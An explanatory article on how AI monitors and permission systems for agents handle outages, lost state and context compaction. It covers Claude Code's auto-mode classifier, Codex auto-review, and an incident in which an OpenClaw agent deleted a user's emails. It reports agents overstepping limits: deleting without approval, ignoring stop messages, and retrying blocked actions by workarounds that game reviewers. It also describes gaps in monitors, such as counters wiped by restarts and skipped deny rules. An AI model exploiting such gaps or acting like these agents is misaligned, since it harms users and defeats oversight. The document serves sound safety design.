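# How AI monitors and permission systems should recover after outages, logging gaps and lost state

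## What a monitor has to remember, and what can happen when it forgets

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and sometimes spending money. Companies that deploy agents usually add other software to check these actions. A monitor is a program or model that watches an AI system's actions and can flag or block them. A permission system decides whether to run an action, refuse it or hold it for a person to review. One product often does both jobs, and both depend on memory. For example, a permission system can't enforce a spending limit without a record of what the agent has already spent.

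A monitor can lose that memory when a server crashes, an update overwrites settings, logging stops, or software that manages a long conversation cuts the early part to save space. Its operators then need a rule for what it does next. It could carry on with what it has left, work in a restricted way, or stop everything until a person has checked. Computer security engineers have worked on versions of this problem since the 1960s, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

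### What the memory contains

The information a monitor or permission system must remember to decide correctly is usually called its state. Most permission decisions about agents depend on state, but some checks don't. For example, a filter that scans an outgoing email for credit card numbers needs only the email.

A monitor's state includes the approvals people have given, each with its scope, such as one command once or any edit in a certain folder until Friday. It also includes boundaries, such as an instruction to leave the production database alone, counters, such as the number of emails sent in the past hour, and budgets that cap money or computing time. The monitor also needs a history of past actions, because an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. For example, reading a file of passwords and opening a connection to an outside server are both ordinary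 in some maintenance work, but an agent that does both may be stealing the passwords, and a monitor with no history cannot connect the two actions.

Losing one of these items can make a permission system stricter or looser, depending on the item. A system that loses an approval becomes stricter because it has to ask the person again. If it loses a boundary or a counter, it becomes looser, and nothing prompts anyone to notice. A crash that wipes everything has both effects, but the added strictness gets the attention because the agent stops and asks.

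### Four different failures

"The monitor failed" can describe four situations that need different responses.

The monitor may be down, so that an action sent to it for checking gets no answer. Its state may be intact on disk, but nothing can read it.

State loss is the erasure or corruption of a monitor's memory by a crash, a restart, an update or a shortened conversation. The monitor can keep running afterwards and answer every request promptly, but some of its answers are wrong, because a spending counter at zero could mean either that the agent has spent nothing or that a restart has wiped the total. The operator's dashboard still shows a healthy service. A rule to refuse actions whenever the check cannot run doesn't help, because the check still runs.

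The memory may be stale, meaning the system still uses it though it no longer matches the world. For example, a manager withdraws an approval at noon, but the permission system keeps using a copy made at eleven.

A logging gap is a period for which the record of actions is incomplete. Even if the monitor worked throughout and blocked everything it should have, nobody can later establish what the agent did, and any counter that relies on the log is too low.

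One incident can produce all of these. Suppose a monitoring server crashes at 14:00 and the company lets the agent continue unchecked for ten minutes. The program that writes the log ran on the same server, so those ten minutes have no record. At 14:10 the server comes back with settings from a noon backup and without any of the approvals people gave that day. The outage is over, but the other three problems remain. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, lists service interruption and stale information among the ways monitors fail, and concludes that designers must specify in advance how a monitor behaves when it fails.

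### During the outage and after it

A system fails closed if it refuses actions when the check on them cannot run, and fails open if it lets them proceed. In software, failing closed depends partly on how programmers handle errors. Under US security requirements reproduced by STIG Viewer (2023), a failure should take the same path through the program as a refusal, so that a function that tests whether a user has authorisation returns "false" when it hits an error. Otherwise, an error can cause the program to skip the check.

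These terms cover only the time when the check is unavailable. Whether the system resumes by itself or stays restricted once the check is available again is a separate choice. A latch is a restriction that stays in force after its cause has gone, until it is deliberately lifted. For example, if a faulty kettle trips a household circuit breaker, the breaker stays off even after the kettle is unplugged. In a manual reset, a person deliberately lifts the latch, and rules for railways and machinery sometimes require this.

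A permission system's behaviour during an outage and its behaviour afterwards are separate design choices. One company's system might refuse every payment while the monitor is down, then resume payments as soon as the server responds. If the server has lost its count of earlier payments, the agent can spend up to the full limit again, even though no unchecked payment went through during the outage. Another company's system might allow small payments during the outage, then hold all further payments until an accountant has compared the day's payments with the limit. This second design may control total spending better, even though it fails open and the first fails closed.

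The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has separate families of requirements for what a product does when part of it breaks ("fail secure") and how it returns to service ("trusted recovery"). A US government control reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SA-8(24) Security and Privacy Engineering Principles* requires that neither the failure nor any recovery action lead to a violation of security policy. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* sets two conditions for resuming, that the problem is resolved and that someone has renewed the system's authority to act. A server coming back online does not meet the second condition, and may not meet the first.

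### A spending limit with a missing counter

Suppose an agent may spend $1,000 a day. By mid-afternoon it has spent $900, when the permission system restarts and loses its count of the spending. The system could respond in any of three obvious ways.

| Response | Further spending allowed | Possible total for the day | Compared with the $1,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the counter to zero | $1,000 | $1,900 | $900 over |
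| Lock all spending | $0 | $900 | $100 unused |
| Rebuild the counter from the payment ledger | $100 | $1,000 | correct |

The third response is reconciliation, which means rebuilding lost state by comparing surviving records with what actually happened. All three responses set the figure that the counter holds after recovery. If L is the limit, S is what the agent has really spent, and R is the counter's figure after recovery, the system will allow a further L − R, so the day's total can reach S + L − R. The agent can therefore exceed the limit by S − R, which is the spending missing from the counter. Resetting sets R to zero, locking sets it to L as though the whole budget had been spent, and reconciliation tries to make it equal to S.

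How bad each mistake is depends on S, which nobody knows. If the counter had been lost in the morning after $50 of spending, a reset would have risked an overspend of only $50, while a lock lasting all day would have blocked $950 of permitted spending. If the counter resets to zero a second time that afternoon, the possible total rises from $1,900 to $2,900. A limit that resets at every restart does not constrain anyone who can cause restarts, and an agent that runs commands on the same machine might well be able to cause them.

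Reconciliation can introduce its own errors because payments can take time to reach a ledger. If $60 of the $900 is still on its way when the system rebuilds the counter, the ledger shows $840, the system allows another $160, and the total can reach $1,060. A common remedy is to add each payment to the counter before sending it, and to keep the counter in storage that survives a crash. A crash between adding the payment and sending it then leaves the counter too high. If the agent has spent $900 and another $60 was counted but never sent, the system allows only $40 more when it should allow $100. This error can make the system refuse payments it should allow, but the ledger can later correct it.

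The method also needs a surviving record that covers every way the agent can spend money and that the agent cannot alter. This is easier for spending because banks and payment firms keep their own records. An approval, however, may be recorded only in the permission system. The ledger lists what the agent paid but not what a person agreed to, so when the record of an approval is lost, the practical course is to ask for approval again.

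### Where the ideas come from

The oldest of these ideas is fail-safe defaults, one of eight design principles for shared computers in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It means that a system should deny access by default and list the conditions that permit it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the principle to E. Glaser in 1965 and argue that it makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse someone who should have access, and that person complains, whereas an error in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let someone in, which "may go unnoticed in normal use".

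The principle protects approvals well when a monitor loses its memory. If nothing runs without a recorded approval, an empty record means refusal. The principle helps less with budgets and boundaries, which rule out some actions where the rest are allowed. For example, an agent with general permission to pay invoices up to a daily cap still has that permission after the cap's counter is lost. For the same protection, a designer has to make the counter a condition of access, so that a missing figure blocks payment instead of counting as zero.

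Saltzer and Schroeder also ask for complete mediation, a check on every access to every object, and they explicitly include start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They are wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because someone may have changed the authority behind it since then. To keep this state from going stale, they require a change in authority to update the remembered results too.

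The US Department of Defense graded the security of computer systems and required those in its highest classes, B3 and A1, to recover after a failure "without a protection compromise". *A Guide to Understanding Trusted Recovery in Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1991, NCSC-TG-022), written for the National Computer Security Center, explains how to achieve this. A crash wipes the processor's registers and main memory, but disks usually survive. The system therefore starts in a maintenance mode, repairs what it can from disk, checks the result against a list of conditions that must always hold, and only then returns to normal work. It does not restore the programs users were running, so users have to restart them. The equivalent for an AI agent would be losing its open sessions and having to request access again.

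The guide distinguishes three kinds of restart by how much is known about the damage. A reboot is enough after a controlled shutdown if the data is known to be consistent. An uncontrolled crash requires an emergency restart, with automatic repair in maintenance mode. If automatic repair fails, administrators must carry out a cold start. Gligor considered it acceptable for people to handle unanticipated failures, even through long and complicated procedures, assuming that a well-designed system has only one or two a year. That argument does not apply to a monitor that loses state every day.

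The guide warns that a recovered system can pass every check and still be wrong. Gligor's example is a rule that users may raise the secrecy level of a file but never lower it. The power fails while the computer is writing a new level to disk, and the half-written result happens to be a valid level that breaks the rule. Checking the file afterwards doesn't reveal the error, because the rule compares the new level with the old one, which may no longer exist. The spending counter has the same weakness, because zero is a valid figure and only someone who knows that an hour earlier it stood at $900 can tell that it is wrong. The guide's main remedy is atomicity, which means that the system carries out each change completely or not at all, so that after a crash it can recover either the old state or the new one.

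Trusted recovery survives in the Common Criteria under the code FPT_RCV. In the edition of November 2022 the family has four components, and three of them form a ladder:

- FPT_RCV.1, manual recovery. After the listed failures the product enters "a maintenance mode where the ability to return to a secure state is provided", and a person does the rest.
- FPT_RCV.2, automated recovery. For at least one type of failure the product returns to a secure state by itself. Where it cannot, it enters maintenance mode.
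- FPT_RCV.3, automated recovery without undue loss. The product must also keep the loss of data within a stated amount and be able to determine which objects it could and could not recover.

The remaining component, FPT_RCV.4 (function recovery), is not part of that hierarchy. It requires individual functions to be atomic, so each one either finishes successfully or recovers to a consistent and secure state.

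For the agent with the missing counter, manual recovery would stop payments until an administrator restored the counter. Automated recovery would rebuild it from the ledger and call for a person only if the ledger was damaged. The third step would add a guarantee, for example that no more than the last five seconds of payments can be missing. The standard lets whoever writes the product's security specification decide how much loss counts as "undue loss".

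An earlier version of the Common Criteria recovery requirement sent a product into maintenance mode after any failure. An official ruling, *When can the FPT_RCV dependency on FPT_TST be argued away?* (2003), instead has the specification list the failures that trigger maintenance mode, such as a power failure or full audit storage. The ruling also removed the automatic link between recovery and self-testing. A self-test after recovery can confirm that the product is secure again, but a product does not need one if its recovery procedure can only succeed or visibly fail.

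### Why "safe" is ambiguous

In everyday use, "fail safe" often means "fail closed", but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it differently. A system that is *fail safe* in NIST's sense stops in a way that prevents damage to data, property and life, though the failure may compromise security. NIST uses *fail secure* for a system that preserves its secure state when it stops, even if something may be damaged. For example, an electrically locked door is fail safe if it unlocks in a power cut, which lets people escape a fire but also lets thieves in. It is fail secure if it stays locked, which protects the contents but traps anyone who needs that door to get out.

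So stopping an agent protects against some harms and causes others. If the permission system cuts off an agent between two steps of moving a customer database, the database may be left unusable. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that an immediate stop can also be unsafe when a robot is balancing, supporting a person or holding something hazardous. The least risky response depends on the task, and may be to retreat in a controlled way or set the load down.

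Security engineers have their own reason to count a stoppage as harm. Saltzer and Schroeder list unauthorised denial of use as one of three types of security violation, alongside unauthorised release and modification of information, and give crashing a system as an example. An attacker who can crash the monitor can get actions past the check if the system fails open, or halt everyone's work at will if it fails closed.

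Restricted modes, or "conservative states", fall between carrying on and stopping completely. An agent might still be allowed to read files but not change them, or it might need a person's approval for every action until someone has rebuilt the counters. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends such modes for robots, provided each has its own explicit boundary rather than a vague instruction to be careful. The system must also save that boundary as part of its state so that it survives the next restart.

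## Claude Code: what a coding agent may do when its safety classifier gives no answer

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. A programmer describes a task, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands on the programmer's computer. In Manual mode, it asks before most edits, commands and network use. Auto mode replaces most of those questions with a second AI model, the classifier, which reviews actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented the mode as a safer option for long tasks than switching off permission checks. Most interactive sessions now start in auto mode by default.

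The classifier's verdict, its decision to allow or block one action, usually comes from a remote server. If the server is overloaded, times out or returns something unreadable, Claude Code has to handle an action that has no verdict.

### How an action gets a decision

Each action passes through a fixed order of checks, and the first one that applies settles the matter:

1. Claude Code looks for a rule that the user or their organisation has written. Rules can allow an action, deny it or force a question to the user. Deny rules come first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a narrow permission cannot override a broad ban.
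2. Without a matching rule, Claude Code approves actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder. It makes an exception for protected files, such as its own settings.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, mainly shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and network operations.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for another way to do the task.

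When auto mode starts, Claude Code also suspends any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because such a rule would let commands skip the classifier. It restores the rule when the user leaves auto mode.

The first two steps work without the classifier, so during an outage the agent can still read the project, edit most of its files and run commands that a narrow rule allows. This is a conservative state of the kind described earlier, and it takes effect automatically because of the order of the checks. If retries keep failing, Anthropic advises users to continue with read-only tasks and come back to the blocked action later.

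Claude Code's requests to the classifier contain the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's actions. They leave out the results of those actions so that hostile text on a web page cannot reach the classifier directly. The classifier finds limits the user has set in conversation, such as "don't push", by rereading the conversation at every check. It has no separate list of these limits, so one can be lost when context compaction replaces older messages with a summary.

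### When no verdict arrives

In many sessions, the server reviews Claude Code's actions as part of the same request that produces the agent's response. In others, Claude Code sends separate requests to the classifier to get a verdict.

Sometimes the server does not offer reviews. A company's gateway may strip out the request for review, or the service may not yet exist in the company's region. Claude Code then switches to sending its own classifier requests, so the action still gets a review, though some accounts pay extra for it.

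If the server offers reviews but gives no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action. This happens when the server's check times out, the response ends before the results arrive, or Claude Code cannot read the results. Claude Code does not switch to its own classifier requests in these cases, although a user can choose them before starting the program.

The denial message indicates whether one retry could help, and Claude Code sometimes waits to delay the next attempt. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it stops the turn (the work that began with the user's last message). Earlier versions denied each action but never stopped the turn, so an agent could spend an outage requesting actions that could not run.

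If Claude Code's safety classifier is overloaded or its answer makes no sense, the action does not run, and a retry often succeeds. A separate safety filter can also refuse the request to the classifier because of something earlier in the conversation. Retrying doesn't help then, because each request contains the same text. The user has to start a new conversation or switch to a mode that asks for approval.

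A conversation can also grow too long for the classifier to read. Claude Code tries to compact it, which makes room for the check but may remove an instruction that the check needs. If it cannot compact the conversation, it asks the user about the action.

Failing closed can stop work for trivial reasons. In earlier versions, an expired login token made every classifier request fail, and auto mode denied every checked action until something refreshed the token. Claude Code now refreshes the token itself and retries once. On Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, a customer's account may lack access to the classifier's model, in which case every check fails until someone grants access.

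The agent also needs to be told whether the classifier blocked an action or failed to judge it. Earlier versions of Claude Code used the same rejection message when the classifier blocked an action and when the safety filter refused the request to the classifier. They also counted both towards the limit on repeated blocks. The current version tells the agent that the filter's refusal is not a judgement on the action and that the agent should continue with other tasks. It doesn't count these refusals towards the limit.

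A verdict can also go stale within seconds. Users can install hooks, scripts that run before or after the agent's actions and can alter them. If a hook changes a command after the server has reviewed it, Claude Code can deny the command, because the review covered different text. If the user changes permission mode while a check is running, Claude Code discards the verdict if it would not have requested one in the new mode. Both rules address Saltzer and Schroeder's concern about remembered results, but over a much shorter period.

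### Restrictions that stay on

Most denials caused by a missing verdict affect only one action, and the next action gets a fresh check. Four restrictions last longer and count as latches. One concerns commands that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory. In auto mode, Claude Code normally handles these commands without the classifier. It shows the user a prompt with a two-minute countdown and denies the command if nobody answers.

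| Cause | Restriction | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier blocks 3 actions in a row, or 20 in total | Auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user instead | The user approves the prompted action |
| Ten responses in a row bring no verdict | The turn stops | The user sends another message |
| Anthropic turns auto mode off on its servers, or the server rejects the account | Auto mode stays off for the rest of the session | The user starts a new session after the server allows auto mode again |
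| Three prompts about deleting critical folders expire unanswered | Claude Code denies further deletions of this kind without asking | The user sends a new message |

None of these resets requires anyone to find out what went wrong. That does little harm after ten missing verdicts, because sending a message only lets the agent try again, and if the server is still failing, Claude Code denies the next action too. The server-side shutdown is similar, because a new session has to get a fresh answer from the server. It is the most inconvenient of the four, since a session keeps auto mode off even if Anthropic restores the service a minute later.

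The reset after repeated blocks is riskier. One approval lets the prompted action run and also returns later decisions to the classifier. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, and in that case a quick reset is reasonable. But an agent that keeps trying different ways to do something it should not do would also be blocked repeatedly. The count that triggers a pause at 20 blocks returns to zero only when it triggers that pause, and users cannot change either threshold.

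Programmers can start Claude Code from a script, with nobody at the keyboard and no other program assigned to answer its prompts. When the classifier blocks 3 actions in a row in such a run, the latest action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. It can continue through dozens of blocks, all of which still hold. However, each new attempt is another chance for a classification error, and nobody is watching the attempts accumulate. If the classifier instead returns ten responses without a verdict, the run ends with an error.

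One check, the final review of a subagent's work, lets the subagent's report through when the classifier is unavailable. A subagent is a second agent, with its own conversation, that Claude Code can give part of a job to. The classifier reviews the task before the subagent starts, then reviews the subagent's actions in the usual order, and finally reviews its work and report before the main agent reads them. If the classifier is unavailable for the final review, Claude Code delivers the report with a note to verify the work before acting on it. If the classifier flags a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a security warning at the top.

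Failing open is less risky here than it would be for a command, because the subagent has already acted and withholding its report would undo nothing. The main agent's later actions also go through the usual checks. But the final review is the check most likely to catch a series of harmless-looking steps that together do harm. During an outage, the main agent has to catch such a series itself, with only the note to prompt it.

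### Handing the decision to a person

Several of these fallbacks rely on the user to judge an action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people do this. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran when a tester approved it.

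The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results in its announcement that auto mode would become the default. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose by approving a bad command, so a developer with a real database at stake may well read more carefully. Each session contained one planted command that was obviously dangerous, so the experiment doesn't show how people and the classifier compare on subtler cases. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the classifier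 blocked harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic's records of real use have different weaknesses. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many approve by reflex, but they reject 39% of prompts that present a whole plan. Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

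If the experiment is even roughly right, a fallback to human approval is a much weaker check than the classifier it replaces. The system still fails closed, since nothing runs without approval, but the person will usually approve. Prompts that follow repeated blocks also probably contain more dangerous commands than ordinary prompts do, because they come after actions the classifier blocked. However, the experiment did not test rare prompts that interrupt hours of unattended work, which may get more attention than the fiftieth prompt in a row.

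On this evidence, Claude Code's practice of denying most actions that lack a verdict seems better than asking the user about each one. Asking would produce a stream of prompts during a long outage, and the testers did worst under those conditions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is compatible with the experiment, because examining one important change is a different task from clearing prompts in the middle of other work.

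Switching to Manual mode during an outage creates another problem because it restores the broad allow rules that auto mode had set aside. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules that are nearly as permissive, such as one allowing any Python program. Manual mode runs commands that match such a rule without a prompt or a classifier check, so users may wrongly think they are checking those commands themselves.

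Users can also avoid the checks. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Users cannot switch to that mode in a session that started without it enabled, but if they are tired of denials they can start a new session with it enabled. If outages are frequent enough to drive users away from auto mode, a strict response to them protects fewer people.

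An approval prompt can even replace a firm ban. *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the program's source code, cites security researchers who found that Claude Code skipped its deny-rule checks for commands with more than 50 parts and showed one general approval prompt instead. It did this because checking each part of a very long command made the interface freeze. Users were therefore asked to approve actions that a deny rule should have blocked, and most users would say yes.

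### How OpenAI's Codex treats a reviewer that times out

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a comparable feature in Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and which network connections it can make. When it needs to go beyond those limits, it requests approval, and a separate reviewer agent can answer in place of the user. Actions inside the sandbox need no review, so Codex can keep working there during a reviewer outage.

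*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped to ask the user. If the reviewer had been unavailable throughout, about 7% of the agent's actions would have received no answer.

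Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. After a denial, it tells the agent not to pursue the same result by a workaround. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise it must stop and ask. Without this distinction, an agent might abandon legitimate work after a timeout or keep retrying a forbidden action after a denial. OpenAI does not state outright whether a timed-out action runs, but it says that execution continues if the reviewer approves, which implies that an action without an answer does not run.

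Codex also differs in how it handles repeated denials, aborting the turn after 3 in a row or after 10 within the turn's last 50 reviews. Trębacz and colleagues explain that stopping makes the agent less likely to game the reviewer. Claude Code leaves that possibility open when it lets an unattended run continue. In Codex, any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. If that rule is taken literally, a timeout would reset it too, so an unreliable reviewer could delay the stop, although the limit of 10 denials in 50 reviews would still apply.

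A Codex user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which receives the user's approval as context and can deny the action again if its policy forbids such overrides. In Claude Code, by contrast, a user's approval at the prompt shown after repeated blocks is final. OpenAI's design protects better against careless approval, but the user's approval may not help if the retry needs a reviewer that has stopped responding.

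The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic, compared with the 97% that Claude Code's users approve. But in OpenAI's tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task. A careful reviewer can therefore approve most requests when most are harmless, so the 97% figure alone is not enough to conclude that users are careless. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is stronger evidence of how carefully people review commands, because it measures what they do when the command is dangerous.

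### What a resumed session remembers

A user can resume a Claude Code conversation after closing the program or after a crash. Which approvals and limits are restored depends on where Claude Code stored them.

| What the user decided | Where it is stored | After the session resumes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may edit files for this session | Memory only | Claude Code asks again |
| "Don't ask again" for a shell command | A settings file in the project | The rule still applies |
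| The permission mode, such as auto or Manual | With the saved session | It depends on how the user resumes |
| A typed instruction, such as "don't push" | The conversation | It returns unless compaction has removed it |

Liu and colleagues examined version 2.1.88 and found that approvals for a single session exist only in memory. When a user resumes a session, Claude Code reloads the conversation but rebuilds its permissions from the settings files and launch options. The user has to approve again any action that needed one of the lost approvals. Copying a conversation into a new session also loses these approvals.

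They describe this as a deliberate choice to treat each session as a separate domain of trust. An approval depends on the circumstances in which the user gave it, and those may have changed when the session resumes. For example, a developer might let the agent edit files freely in an experimental copy of a project, then resume a week later after switching to the version that customers use. Restoring the approval would save a few prompts, but the agent could then edit the customer version without asking.

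Claude Code saves a "don't ask again" answer for a shell command in the project's settings, so it applies to all future sessions in that project. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

The permission mode can matter more than any single approval because it determines which actions need approval at all. According to Anthropic, the current version of Claude Code restores the earlier mode, with some exceptions, when a user continues the last conversation from a terminal or resumes one by its identifier or unique name. If the user picks the session from a list, or a script resumes it without a person present, it starts in the mode that a new session would have. However, Claude Code usually restores plan mode, in which the agent proposes changes without making them, even when the session is picked from the list, and it does so under certain conditions in unattended runs.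 Restoring plan mode is cautious because an old restriction is less dangerous to bring back than an old permission.

When Claude Code resumes after a crash, it also does not rerun any command that was interrupted. The user approved one attempt, and that attempt may have done part of its work before the crash.

GitLab, whose platform stores and builds software, has proposed that its coding agent, Duo, keep users' approvals between sessions. Duo currently forgets every approval when a session ends. GitLab argues in *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions* that asking again creates friction "without any security benefit" when the user has already deliberately decided to trust a tool. Duo would instead read the user's choices from a file at the start of each session. The file would have separate lists of actions to allow, ask about and deny, and the most restrictive matching entry would apply.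 A user could allow all commands for npm, a tool that installs and runs JavaScript packages, but still have Duo ask before publishing a package. Rules set by the user's organisation would override the file.

Whether GitLab is right about the security benefit depends on what the user meant to approve. Someone who always allows a command that lists files has approved the command itself, so asking again next week adds little. Permission to run any npm command is riskier because npm can run scripts that come with a project. A user who granted it in their own project might later open a stranger's project containing a malicious script, and the saved approval would cover that script too. Claude Code's saved rules carry less of this risk because they normally apply within one project, while GitLab's file would apply across the user's projects.

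GitLab's proposal would also save restrictions between sessions, so a user who forbids a destructive command would not have to forbid it again each time. In the planned first version, software on the user's computer would enforce these bans. Enforcement on GitLab's servers would come later. GitLab has settled the storage method and file format but has paused the project before building the rest.

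## Restrictions that disappeared: shortened conversations and reset settings

A user's restriction can disappear even when every server is working and every check gets an answer. An agent's software may shorten the conversation and drop the message that contained the restriction, or a program may restart with different settings from the ones the user chose. In both cases, the agent keeps working and asks fewer questions than it should, so the user may not notice until something has gone missing.

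### How compaction loses an instruction

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). An agent's conversation includes the user's messages, the agent's replies and the contents of every file or email it has read, so a long task can fill the window. Context compaction makes room in four steps:

1. The software that runs the agent tracks the length of the conversation. It usually acts when the window is 90 to 95% full, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.
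2. It asks a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarise the work so far.
3. It replaces the conversation with the summary.
4. The agent continues from there. When the window fills again, the software summarises the old summary together with the newer work.

A fact in a project file survives this process because the agent can read the file again. An instruction that the user typed may exist only in the conversation, and if one summary omits it, later summaries will too. Salle and colleagues suggest that models drop such instructions because they summarise what they need to continue the task. An agent can continue sorting emails without the instruction to ask before deleting any.

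Claude Code's classifier also relies on the conversation for limits such as "don't push", so compacting the conversation can remove such a limit from both the agent's context and its monitor's. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a hard guarantee. Claude Code reads deny rules from settings files and applies them in every permission mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. A user who wants to approve each push can write an ask rule instead. Both rules match a command as written, so they suit limits that name a specific command. A limit such as "leave anything the finance team uses alone" is much harder to write as a rule.

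### Summer Yue's inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted on X that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent running on her Mac mini, had started deleting her email without permission. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reproduces her account. She had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction.

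*When AI agents misfire*, in The Indian Express, describes Yue's screenshots, which include a message from the agent saying that it would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. She told it several times to stop, but couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes. The agent said in a message afterwards that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, but Fortune (2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, speaking at Mobile World Congress, as saying that it deleted the entire inbox.

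Compaction is Yue's own explanation, but she did not claim to have settled the matter. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wrote that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and had not worked out whether she had missed one. When she later asked the agent if it remembered her rule, it replied that it did and had broken it. Her question restated the rule, so this reply is poor evidence that the rule was still in the agent's context during the deletions. Losing the first instruction doesn't explain why the agent carried on after new messages telling it to stop.

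Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-created the task under controlled conditions. They gave an agent an inbox and tools to list, read and delete emails, and told it to suggest deletions but not delete anything until they approved. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it and sent a short message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

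Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. Unapproved deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost it (37%) and in 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%). When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13.

Those 13 sessions suggest that the missing instruction was not the only cause. The agent received the "continue" message only after compaction and may have treated it as permission. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out. Repeating the original instruction would leave that error in the summary.

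### How often instructions survive

Wang and colleagues also ran a larger test. They added a single instruction to the first user message of a conversation of about 100,000 tokens, had several models and simpler programs compact the conversation, and used another model to judge whether the summary still contained the instruction. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived. In one set of conversations, about 90% survived when the researchers cut the conversations to 10,000 tokens, and fewer survived as the conversations grew longer. Labelling the instruction as important helped somewhat, raising the survival rate from 24% to 38% with one combination of model and prompt.

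Salle and colleagues found much better survival in real work. They took 44 sessions in which people had used Claude Code and the software had compacted the conversation at least once. From these they extracted 269 user instructions, and 81% were still present in the next summary. The losses varied greatly by type:

| Type of instruction | Share lost at the next compaction |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
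| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

The overall figure looks better than the figure for restrictions because instructions about what to build were the largest group. The overall loss also depends on the judge, and was 24.5% instead of 19% when the judge was a model from another company.

The gap between 17% and 81% probably comes from the test conditions. Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open models and added instructions that had little to do with the surrounding conversation. In the Claude Code sessions, the instructions concerned the work in progress, so a summary was more likely to include them. The second figure is a better guide to coding agents, but it still means users lost more than a third of their "don't touch this" instructions in a single compaction.

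Long tasks involve many compactions. Salle and colleagues also ran agents on ProgramBench, a test in which an agent rebuilds a program without seeing its source code. The task has three rules against cheating: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although each summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

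Developers could easily miss this loss, because the two models with the largest context windows scored about the same no matter how early the software compacted their conversations. But the experiment doesn't show that missing rules lead to cheating, because the agents that cheated had started doing so before the first compaction.

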